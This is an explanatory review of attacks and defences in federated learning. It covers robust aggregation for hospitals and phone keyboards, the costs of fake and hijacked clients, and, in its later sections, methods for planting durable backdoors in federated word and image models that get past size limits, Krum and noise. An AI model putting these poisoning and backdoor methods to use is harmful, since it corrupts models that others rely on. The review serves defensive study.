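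In a second experiment, which comes closer to a test, ten honest workers each held images of only one handwritten digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients. The server again mixed neighbouring updates before applying Krum, the trimmed mean or one of two medians. All four methods failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A limit of one quarter corresponds to a *B* of about 1.4, but nobody measured *B* precisely for these data, so the match is only suggestive.

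### Ways to reduce the differences

Karimireddy and his coauthors proposed bucketing, which makes updates more alike before a robust rule combines them. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of *s*, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance between honest groups by *s*. However, one corrupt update corrupts its group's average, so the corrupt share of the rule's inputs can become *s* times as large. In their test with no attackers, groups of two raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%. Under the mimic attack, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 78.6%.

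Small consortia have too few members for this. An honest majority of groups requires *n*/*s* to exceed 2*f*. Four hospitals in pairs make two groups, so a single corrupt hospital spoils half of them. Six hospitals in pairs make three groups, which can tolerate one corrupt member but not two.

A larger model can also help if it has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same model, so *G* is zero. The honest updates grow more alike as training proceeds, and an attacker who keeps pushing the model away from that point stands out. Karimireddy and his coauthors proved that training can then reach the best model if *B* is small enough for the share of attackers. This does not work if two hospitals would give the same scan different diagnoses, because no single model can match both.

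More data per hospital may also raise the limit. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derived the differences between gradients from a statistical model of regression instead of assuming values for *G* and *B*. In their analysis, the quantity that replaces *B*² falls in proportion to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. With enough examples, the extra condition on *B* disappears and the limit returns to one half. The part of the differences between gradients that depends on this quantity also shrinks during training, as the model approaches its best setting.

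This is consistent with the lower limit because Toso and his coauthors consider a narrower class of problems. They assume that the clients' input data have the same spread in every direction, so every client's data are equally informative about every parameter. This excludes the uninformative hospitals that the proof of the lower limit relies on. They also assume new examples in every round, which a hospital with 30 patients, like one in FLamby's heart-disease data, cannot provide for a hundred rounds. If the honest hospitals' best models differ, attackers can still cause an error proportional to that difference, however much data there is.

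### Four heart hospitals and six skin clinics

Malkani tested eight aggregation rules on three FLamby datasets in more than 54,000 training runs. The heart-disease data come from four hospitals with 30 to 199 training patients each. The breast-cancer survival data come from six regions with 40 to 248 patients each. The skin-lesion data come from six centres with 351 to 9,930 images each. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, and so did each pair of hospitals.

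Several rules have no guarantee in groups this small, and Malkani did not train models with them. With four hospitals, Krum would score each update by its distance to the nearest other update, so an attacker could tie for the best score by submitting an update close to any one hospital's.

| Rule | Four members, one corrupt | Six members, one corrupt | Six members, two corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
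| Coordinate-wise median | valid | valid | valid |
| Geometric median | valid | valid | valid |
| Centred clipping | valid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | valid | same as median |
| Krum, MultiKrum | needs 5 | valid | needs 7 |
| Bulyan | needs 7 | needs 7 | needs 11 |

The eighth rule, the plain average, gives no protection to begin with. No rule is valid when two of four hospitals are corrupt, because that is half of the group.

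These conditions count hospitals, but many systems weight each hospital by its number of patients. On the skin images, weighting raised the plain average's score from 49.6% to 54.8% when every centre was honest. But one centre holds 53.4% of those images, so a weighted median always returns that centre's update, whatever the other five send. When that centre attacked, accuracy under the weighted median fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. A system can avoid this problem by first discarding suspicious updates with a rule that counts each hospital equally, and only then applying the weights.

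### Which honest hospitals lose

Malkani measured how much each hospital influenced the model when all of them were honest. The unweighted medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were furthest from the others, whatever their size. In the heart data this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which had between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence. A median weighted by number of patients gave it no influence.

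The largest centre was the outlier in the skin data. The unweighted median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share, and the overall score fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. The smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median. Under the weighted median, which copies the largest centre, the second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients dropped from 74.3% to 43.1%. Krum did worst, losing 26 points on the skin data and 13 on the breast-cancer data compared with plain averaging. In the breast-cancer data, it chose the region with the fewest patients more than four times as often as an equal share would imply.

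The loss does not always occur. Centred clipping stayed within 0.2 points of the plain average on two datasets and did 2.5 points better on the third. The unweighted median also improved the heart model, both on average and for the worst-served hospital, even though it discounted the Swiss data. So a hospital can lose influence without its patients being worse off. The models were all simple, and some regions had so few deaths in their test data that their individual results are unreliable.

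Protection against an actual attacker also varied. On the skin and breast-cancer data, one attacker lowered scores by an average of about 9 points across attacks under plain averaging, and by at most 5.5 points under the robust rules. With the four heart hospitals, the unweighted robust rules reached 64% to 65% under attack, no better than the 64.3% from plain averaging. When an attacker stayed one standard deviation from the honest average, the score of the worst-served honest hospital barely changed under plain averaging but fell 9.5 points under the median.

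Much of the damage in a small group comes from losing an honest member's data. Malkani separated this loss from the effect of the attack itself by training again without the attacking hospital. When Cleveland, which has 41% of the heart patients, turned corrupt, the median lost 19.1 points, all because Cleveland's honest data were missing, so even a perfect detector of attackers would not have recovered them. On the skin images, however, when the largest centre attacked, the weighted median lost 11.4 points from the missing data and another 25.1 from the attack.

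### Open data and signed contracts

The people whose writing trains a language model differ from one another much more than hospitals do, even when they are all honest. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that such models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, because their training data come largely from unverified users, they have enormous numbers of parameters, and honest users disagree. People complete "my name is" or "vaccines are" in different ways, and collecting more data from each user does not make them agree. This makes it hard to tell a malicious user from an unusual one.

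Their formal argument is about the average of the users' vectors, such as gradients. If every vector has length at most Δ, and *f* of *N* users are malicious, no method can guarantee a squared error of *f*²Δ² / 2(*N* − *f*)² or less. The proof again uses two possible honest groups that the server cannot tell apart. The researchers expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, so with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, no method could guarantee a squared error below about a million.

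That squared error of a million is a distance of a thousand, and the users' vectors may be a million long, so the unavoidable error is about 0.1% of their length. This is roughly the attackers' share of the users, and it does not grow relative to the vectors' length as the model gets larger. An attacker might still do harm by concentrating the error in one direction, but the theorem does not show that this would change what the model does. The stronger part of the argument is that more honest data won't remove the disagreement, and that fake accounts may make it doubtful that even a majority of users are honest.

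A hospital consortium differs on that last point because its members know one another. El-Mhamdi and his coauthors contrast user data with data from sensors that someone owns and audits, and they call for ways to certify data providers. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that hospitals or banks are unlikely to tamper with updates because they have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. They also found that false training data had no effect in their simulations of such groups, even under plain averaging. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) also considers organisations less likely than phones to come under an attacker's control. According to *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, even a network of two sites typically needs legal agreements. Such agreements could give an auditor access to a hospital's records and labels, which would be impractical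 for millions of phones.

Contracts make corrupt members less likely, but they do not help the server handle corrupt updates. A hospital can keep to its contract and still send such updates because of an intruder or a mislabelled export. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* proposes a system for deciding who may join, but leaves model poisoning to other protections.

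How much safety a contract provides therefore also depends on the limit. Suppose each of six hospitals independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. A consortium with *B* = 2 exceeds its limit if at least one hospital is compromised, which has a probability of about 11%. A consortium with *B* = 1 exceeds its limit only if two or more are compromised, which has a probability of 0.6%. If the hospitals all use software from the same supplier, the risks are no longer independent, and a single breach could compromise most of them.

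## Phone keyboards and the cost of controlling many devices

One or two corrupt hospitals can spoil a model trained by a consortium of six, but a keyboard app learns from millions of phones, and an attacker would find it much harder to control the same share of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and Google make the strongest case that federated systems of this size are safe from untargeted attacks.

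### What it costs to control a phone

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a realistic test should assume false data from at most 0.1% of clients, or false updates from at most 0.01%. For Gboard, which has a billion installations, that means a million phones supplying false data or 100,000 sending false updates. The limit for false data is higher because an attacker can supply it without breaking into the phone's operating system, whereas sending false updates requires doing so.

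At an estimated price of about $25 per cheap phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, and a quarter of all Gboard phones, the share that some published attacks assume, would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, but would have to hide it from anti-malware services and keep up with frequent changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords, committing advertising or bank fraud, or demanding ransoms. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably also take over the server, and then no aggregation rule would help.

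These limits are expert judgments from surveys and discussions among specialists, not counts of compromised phones. A billion installations may also be the wrong total, because an attacker only needs a share of the phones eligible for one model. About 35.5 million phones were available for the Japanese keyboard model that Daly and colleagues describe. In that pool, 0.01% is 3,550 phones, which would cost about $89,000.

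### Results with plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three systems. For FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters, they split the work of 3,400 writers among 34,000 clients. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, among 5,000. Each round used 50 clients for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the others, and training lasted 500 or 1,000 rounds.

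In the data attacks, compromised clients gave their examples wrong labels, for instance by swapping the first class with the last. They also added noisy copies until each compromised client held 20,000 examples, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, while an honest client had about 20 in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. In the update attacks, compromised clients sent enormous updates in a harmful direction. The table gives the accuracy under plain averaging.

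| Task | Clients | No attack | False data from 0.1% | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The last column is the least reliable. The FEMNIST figures come from the paper's introduction, but its evaluation section starts from 82.3% and reports losses of about 5 points from false data and 2 from false updates, so the two sections disagree about which attack does more damage. The paper also does not explain how it simulated 0.01% of 1,000 clients, which is a tenth of a client.

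A single compromised client can move a plain average anywhere, so these small losses need explaining. The reason Shejwalkar and colleagues give is that the server rarely picks a compromised client. If 0.1% of clients are compromised, the probability that a round of 50 includes at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

or about one round in twenty. At 0.01%, it is about one round in 200.

Their measure of accuracy is the highest that the model reached in any round. They note that once the server picks a client that sends false updates, a model trained by plain averaging learns nothing more. The accuracy it had reached before then still counts. If 0.01% of clients send false updates, the server first picks one after about 200 rounds on average, when the model may already be quite good. The chance of picking one within 500 rounds is about 92%. A developer who noticed the collapse could go back to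 a saved copy, so the measure has some practical meaning, but it does not show that training survives the attack.

Real systems also use much larger rounds. The Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round. With 0.01% of phones compromised, about 48% of such rounds would include at least one, and with 0.1%, nearly all would. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, drawing more clients per round also made false updates more harmful under plain averaging. Rare selection of compromised phones therefore protects a small simulation much better than it would protect a real keyboard, so the case that real keyboards are safe has to rest on something other than plain averaging.

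### Limiting the length of updates and the amount of data

The simplest remedy is norm bounding, which is centred clipping with the reference point fixed at zero. The server shortens any update whose length (its norm) exceeds τ before averaging. With this limit, one phone in a round of 6,500 can move the average by at most τ/6,500, so large rounds reduce an attacker's influence.

In the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, norm bounding reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every client was honest, the same as the plain average. With compromised clients at or below the proposed limits, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about a point under norm bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss was below one point in most settings. They also ran one test for 5,000 rounds with false updates from 0.1% of clients to see whether small effects would build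 up. Accuracy did not fall under MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding.

Norm bounding also takes little compute. The server measures each update once, whereas MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. With 10% of FEMNIST clients compromised, norm bounding lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean, even though the trimmed mean has stronger theoretical guarantees.

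Capping the amount of data each client may use is another simple defence, particularly against false data. A FEMNIST client trains in batches of ten examples and goes through its data five times. It therefore takes ten training steps with 20 examples but 10,000 with 20,000 examples, which lets it move much further from the shared model. A cap of 100 times the average would allow 1,000 steps. With that cap, Shejwalkar and colleagues found negligible losses of accuracy on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 1% of clients compromised, even under plain averaging. On Purchase, plain averaging still lost some accuracy.

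Whether either defence works depends on who applies it. A phone whose owner supplies false data still runs the original software, which can enforce the cap. A phone that sends false updates can ignore any limit in its own software, so the server has to check the update's length. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so the protocol would have to make each phone prove that its update is short enough. Differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one person, also usually requires shortening long updates, so some systems already do it.

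### How many clients each round needs

A robust rule that relies on an honest majority needs that majority in every round. If 20% of a large pool is compromised and each round uses ten clients, six or more of the ten will be compromised in about six rounds in a thousand. A training run of 500 rounds would have about three such rounds on average, and about a 4% chance of having none.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients the server should draw. Let β be the compromised share of all clients, *T* the number of rounds and *p* the desired probability that every round has an honest majority. It is enough to draw

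2 + ln(4*T* / (1 − *p*)) / *D*, where *D* = ½ ln(1 / (4β(1 − β)))

clients per round, rounding up. *D* measures how far β is from one half. It shrinks towards zero as β approaches one half, so the required number grows without limit. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives these numbers.

| Compromised share of all clients | Clients per round |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 |
| 1% | 10 |
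| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to robust rules. Judging by the table, this may be because they tested with 1% of clients compromised, when ten clients per round are already enough, and their usual rounds had 25 or 50.

Allouah and colleagues ran an experiment on FEMNIST with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, and combined the updates with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives 57, which is sufficient but not the minimum.

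An honest majority is only the minimum, because the server must also decide how many attackers its rule should allow for in each round. In another experiment, 15 of 150 clients were Byzantine and each round had 26 clients. To be 99% sure of never underestimating the number of attackers, the server had to allow for 11, which is 42% of the round although only 10% of all clients were corrupt. Allowing for more attackers increases the error that remains however long training lasts. With a good rule, that error is proportional to

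(*b* / *m*) · (σ² / *K* + ζ²)

where the server allows for *b* attackers among *m* clients. Here σ² is the random noise in a gradient, ζ² measures how much the honest clients' data differ, and *K* is the number of training steps that each client takes before it reports. Larger rounds help because the corrupt share of a large sample is closer to the true share, so the server can use a smaller *b*/*m*. The benefit levels off, however. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them corrupt, the theory predicts little further gain beyond about 190 clients per round.

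Taking more local steps averages out some of the noise, as momentum does, but without requiring the same phone to return in later rounds. When Allouah and colleagues increased *K* from 5 to 35, the models became more accurate under the stronger attacks. Extra steps do not reduce ζ², because they do not change the differences in how people write.

If 0.1% of a keyboard's phones are compromised, a corrupt majority in any round is practically impossible. Over 500 rounds of 50 phones each, the chance that no round has more than two compromised phones is about 99%. The sampling argument is therefore sound if the 0.1% figure is right.

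### Fake phones and hijacked phones

That 0.1% could be far too low if an attacker can enrol fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the developer already prevents such Sybil attacks. They argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it uses federated learning. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish how well the checks work. According to *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

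*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the prices of fake and hijacked clients. It assumes that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device, such as a camera or router, for $1, and that 1% of such devices run the target application. The attacker must therefore buy 100 devices, for $100, to get each hijacked client. A fake client costs only $1 because it can run on any device.

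Fake clients have no real data, which limits what they can do. In the basic attack, they choose a model with random parameters and send updates that push the shared model towards it. Mozaffari and his coauthors propose a mixed attack that is almost as cheap. The attacker hijacks a few real clients, uses their images to train a generative model, and gives its synthetic images to the fake clients. With these images, the attacker can estimate what honest updates look like and then shift the false updates as far as the server's rule allows. The devices the attacker bought while looking for real clients can serve as the fake clients, so a mixed attack with *h* hijacked clients among *m* costs 100*h* or *m* dollars, whichever is larger.

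The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients, when about 10% of all clients are malicious. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Rule | No attack | 112 fake ($112) | 1 hijacked, 110 fake ($111) | 100 hijacked ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1% | 49.0% | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 27.3% |
| MultiKrum | 83.4% | 82.1% | 48.2% | 34.2% |
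| Norm bounding, τ = 0.5 | 78.9% | 52.5% | 49.5% | 41.7% |
| Norm bounding, τ = 2 | 83.7% | 25.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Hijacking one client makes the attack much more effective against MultiKrum, which easily detects updates made without knowledge of the real data. That client had only one picture of an aeroplane and none for three of the ten classes. With five hijacked clients, at a cost of $500, the attack lowered MultiKrum's accuracy to 35.7%, close to the result of the $10,000 attack. The synthetic images were essential, since MultiKrum still reached 76.9% when the fake clients used only copies of the five clients' own images. Without synthetic images, the attacker's sample updates were too similar to show how much honest updates vary.

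Norm bounding weakened late in training because honest updates shrink as the model improves, while attackers can keep sending updates of the maximum length, τ. If honest updates shrink to a tenth of τ and 10% of clients send updates of length τ, the combined length of the attackers' updates is greater than that of the other 90%. If only 0.1% of clients are malicious, the combined length of their updates is about a hundredth of the honest total. A lower τ postpones the problem but slows honest learning, which is why the stricter limit in the table loses about five points even without an attack.

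The damage was also much smaller on FEMNIST, which had 3,400 original clients. A mixed attack costing $400, again with 10% of clients malicious, lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 82.8% with MultiKrum and from 86.4% to 83.6% with norm bounding at the stricter limit. Hijacking 340 real clients for $34,000 lowered accuracy to 81.7% and 81.5%, respectively.

These experiments are compatible with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because Mozaffari and his coauthors tested no malicious share below 5%, fifty times the proposed limit for false data, and did not test plain averaging. They suggest that an attacker could afford a 10% share when a system has a thousand clients and weak checks. A larger system requires proportionally more malicious clients. To reach 10% of the total, the attacker would have to add about 3.9 million fake phones to the 35.5 million available for the Japanese keyboard, or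 about 111 million to a billion. At $1 each, the fake phones would cost about $3.9 million or $111 million.

The prices are assumptions and may not fit phones. If most hijacked phones already have the keyboard, an attacker would not have to buy a hundred to find one that has it. But a hijacked phone that passes security checks probably costs more than a hijacked camera. Without such checks, a fake phone could cost much less than $1, because one computer can imitate several phones at once.

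The usual check is attestation, in which a device supplies evidence that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. If attestation works, it brings the cost of a fake phone closer to that of a real one. It also makes false updates harder to send, but it cannot detect whether someone is deliberately typing misleading text on a genuine phone. In the newer Google system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026, phones no longer compute updates, so the system's safety depends on how much harm false data can do.

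### False data compared with false updates

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false data a weaker attack than fabricated updates, because an update computed from data cannot take every possible value. Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so a client would have to fabricate its update to report 50.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* proves that in some systems this difference disappears. The proof covers personalised federated learning, in which each user has a model of their own and a penalty keeps it close to the shared one. It assumes that the error has no misleading low points (it is convex) and that users who supply enough data end up with the model they want. In the simplest version, the update that a user sends is proportional to the gap between the user's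 own model and the shared one. An attacker can then replace a false update with false data in three steps:

1. Find the false update that would hold the shared model at the attacker's target.
2. Work out which personal model would produce that update.
3. Label enough examples according to that personal model for the unmodified software to learn it.

In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. About 2,000 false examples were enough, compared with 60,000 honest ones.

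The theorem shows that such data exist, but they may be easy to spot. In linear regression, one false example is always enough, but its size must grow in proportion to the number of users, and its label with the square of that number. If the attacker uses examples of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users, so a thousand times as many users require a million times as many examples. A cap on each user's data would stop this attack long before the system reached the size of a phone network. Another defence in the paper limits each user's influence by basing the penalty on the distance between the two models instead of its square. It stopped the corresponding attack with false updates.

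The theorem generally doesn't cover deep neural networks, although it can apply when only the last layer is trained. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether false data could still imitate false updates in these networks. They computed a harmful update and adjusted the pixels of a few images until training on those images produced something close to it. An exact match may be impossible, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers while a network usually has many more parameters.

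The imitation worked in some settings. When 1% of each training batch consisted of false images designed to copy the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, three of four runs under plain averaging broke down completely. With 5%, the attack also drastically reduced accuracy under MultiKrum, even though the rule was set to tolerate 10%. But the false images did not make training collapse when the network used Adam, a common training method that rescales each update. With 20% false images, the network's best accuracy fell from 67.1% to about 62%, and reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of 4. Direct false updates reduced accuracy under Adam to the level of guessing with only 1% corruption.

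The attacker in these experiments saw the current model at every step and made new images each time. A phone's owner would normally have to break into the phone to see the model and change the data this way, and could then send a false update directly. In Google's newer system, an attacker cannot revise uploaded examples as training proceeds. The experiments therefore show that false data can badly damage a neural network, but not that an attacker could do this through phones in practice.

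Some attacks fall between the two kinds. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) describe a client that uses only correctly labelled examples but changes the training software to select the hardest ones, so the shared model performs worse on new data. They allow for up to 10% of clients to be compromised, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for false data.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a theoretical reason for false updates to be worse. Earlier work had shown that the two kinds of corruption do similar harm to a model's fit to its training examples. They studied performance on new examples instead, using a measure called stability: how much the model's errors can change if one honest example is replaced. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do badly on new ones. For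 convex problems and a near-optimal aggregation rule, they proved that *f* corrupt workers out of *n* add instability in proportion to

*f* / (*n* − *f*) for false data, and at least √(*f* / (*n* − 2*f*)) for false updates

leaving out constant factors. The second result holds when at least a third of the workers are corrupt. With 40 corrupt workers out of 100, the expressions are 0.67 and 1.4. With 49, they are 0.96 and 4.9. False data therefore add a limited amount of instability even when almost half of the workers are corrupt, while the effect of false updates keeps growing.

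The proof for false updates uses attackers who watch the messages from honest workers. They send the same moderate value in every round, but if they detect a change in a single honest example, they switch to an enormous value, and the model then moves in the opposite direction. Attackers with false data can't react this way because they must choose the data before training starts. When fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound for false updates but no matching lower bound, so it is still unproved that false updates are worse in this sense at the small shares of corrupt workers that are realistic for phones.

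## One participant planting a backdoor in a federated model

To make a keyboard model worse in general, an attacker has to outweigh the updates that all the honest phones send from ordinary text. Training it to finish one particular sentence with a chosen word is easier, because few honest phones hold text relevant to that sentence. The change also barely affects measured accuracy. If the sentence makes up one in 100,000 test examples, getting it wrong every time lowers accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. Large networks have ample capacity to learn such an exception alongside their main task.

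### A single participant in a single round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, tested this attack on two tasks. For image classification, 100 participants split the CIFAR-10 photographs between them, and the server picked ten participants per round. For next-word prediction, the participants were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and the server picked 100 per round. The attacker wanted the image model to classify certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall. One goal for the word model was to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Anyone who types those words triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need access to the user's phone.

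False training data alone had little effect, because averaging divides each update by the number of participants in the round. One update in a hundred contributes 1% of the average, and later honest updates soon erase its effect. But plain averaging does not limit the size of an update, so a participant can enlarge theirs enough to cancel the division. Late in training, the honest updates largely cancel one another, so the shared model becomes almost exactly the one the attacker wanted. The mean has a breakdown point of zero for the same reason. Here the attacker uses that weakness to install a model that works normally except for the backdoor.

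With this method, one participant in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the main task. One participant could also plant ten sentences at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while reducing main-task accuracy by less than 1%.

The effect then faded at a rate that depended on the backdoor. Even a weak one, with a common trigger phrase and a fairly rare final word, worked for more than 20 rounds. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in honest participants' data. Backdoors planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly because honest updates were still large, while those planted near the end of training tended to last.

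An attacker with several participants can renew the backdoor whenever the server draws one of them. On the Reddit task, eight participants, or 0.01% of the total, achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds, although the server would draw one of the eight in only about one round in a hundred. Attackers who supplied only false data needed 2.5% of participants, or about 2,080 people, for a similar result, according to the paper's results, though its introduction gives the number as 400. On the image task, 1% of participants sending false updates did as well as 20% supplying only false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic share of phones sending false updates, so their evidence about untargeted attacks does not show that plain averaging is safe from backdoors.

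About a quarter of the phones available for Google's Japanese keyboard model took part in at least one round of training. If the server had used plain averaging with no limit on the length of each phone's update, one compromised phone would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of being able to replace the model.

### Size limits and rare inputs

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found that simple defences blocked much of the backdoor's effect. They trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 people per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s in certain people's handwriting as 1s, while honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s in the same handwriting. Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of attackers. The attack was less successful with one attacker every ten rounds (0.33%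 of clients) than with one in every round (3.3%), and they concluded that it weakens when attackers make up less than about 1% of clients.

The server then limited the length of updates. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack even with an attacker in every round and hardly affected the main task. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself but worked better when the server also added a little random noise.

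*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the tests on text, where the same defences gave less protection. With a size limit, three Reddit backdoors still succeeded about 60% to 70% of the time, and one in a model that classifies the tone of tweets succeeded 43% of the time. Noise reduced the tweet rate to 35%, but lowered the Reddit rates by only about five percentage points.

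Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails* with backdoors for inputs that honest clients almost never have, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records labelled as 1s, and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative. They could plant such backdoors on five tasks with 200 to 80,000 clients when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious.

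The strongest attackers in the paper kept each update within the size limit and built up the backdoor over many rounds. With one attacker every ten rounds, these updates got past size limits, added noise, Krum, MultiKrum and the geometric median. Attackers who only supplied false data got past the size limit and the geometric median, but Krum stopped them in the two tasks for which the paper shows results, and MultiKrum stopped them in one.

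The two papers are compatible because honest clients in the 2019 experiments could hold correct examples of the targeted digits. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when honest clients held 90% of them. More honest participants help only if some of them have examples of the inputs the attacker targets.

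Strict defences also excluded honest clients with unusual data. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never chose an update from any of them. MultiKrum occasionally did, when several of these clients appeared in the same round. The Swiss heart hospital had the same problem, except that here the model needed the excluded data to resist the backdoor.

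Attackers can exploit rare words in language models in a similar way. A model stores a set of numbers for each word, called an embedding, and honest clients change it only when their text contains that word. In the Reddit model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, embeddings made up 94% of the parameters. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) found that a limit on update size loose enough to preserve normal accuracy hardly reduced the final success rate of rare-word backdoors. Even with enough added noise to noticeably harm the main task, the success rate stayed at about 75%.

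Wang and colleagues also proved that checking whether a network differs anywhere from the correct function is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can find every possible backdoor. The proof concerns the worst case, so a detector might still find most of the backdoors that attackers use.

### How long the effect lasts

A backdoor fades when honest updates change the parameters that store it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, therefore studied attacks that avoid the parameters honest updates change most. They used a Reddit word model with 8,000 devices, ten per round, and a size limit on updates. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success in 11 rounds, while theirs took 67. With 100 devices per round, the ordinary backdoor took 56 rounds and theirs took 154.

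In the larger test, 150 of the 300,000 updates (0.05%) were malicious, but the attacker supplied one of the 100 updates in each round it joined. If those 150 rounds were consecutive, an attacker relying on random selection would have had to control about 1% of all devices to take part that often.

Using *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for these attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of Neurotoxin depended on whether the malicious clients all had the same data. They also report that the original experiments used the same examples to train and test the backdoor, which could make it look more effective than it was.

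Some newer backdoors last much longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and then left. The server used FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, shortens long ones and adds noise. The new backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 further rounds, while older backdoors gradually faded.

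In a model that trains for 3,000 rounds, like the Japanese keyboard, a backdoor that lasts 154 rounds survives until release only if the attacker plants it near the end. The attacker could plant one that lasts 1,000 rounds at any time in the final third. If the server moves the shared model further towards each round's average, honest updates overwrite the backdoor faster, but Dao and colleagues found that the attacker can also plant it faster.

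### Defences in recent tests

Dao and colleagues assumed that 10% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten per round, they compared a single-round attack that used oversized updates to attacks spread over 300 rounds. The table gives the success rates.

| Rule | Oversized updates, one round | Repeated, fixed trigger | Repeated, optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
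| Size limit | 0.0% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 100% |

Limiting the size of updates completely stopped the 2018 attack but did little against repeated moderate updates. The repeated attack was more successful under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging. Krum was the best defence against repeated attacks with a fixed trigger, but one of the worst against the single-round attack. In that attack, the malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other.

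Poisoning accounts for only part of the 100% in the last column. An optimised trigger is a pattern that the attacker adjusts until it resembles the target class, and such patterns fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had taken part. Poisoning may also account for only part of the success of *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which optimises its trigger too. That attack used a single client that the server was expected to draw about five times in 50 rounds, and reached success rates of 70% to 100% in most settings against 12 defences.

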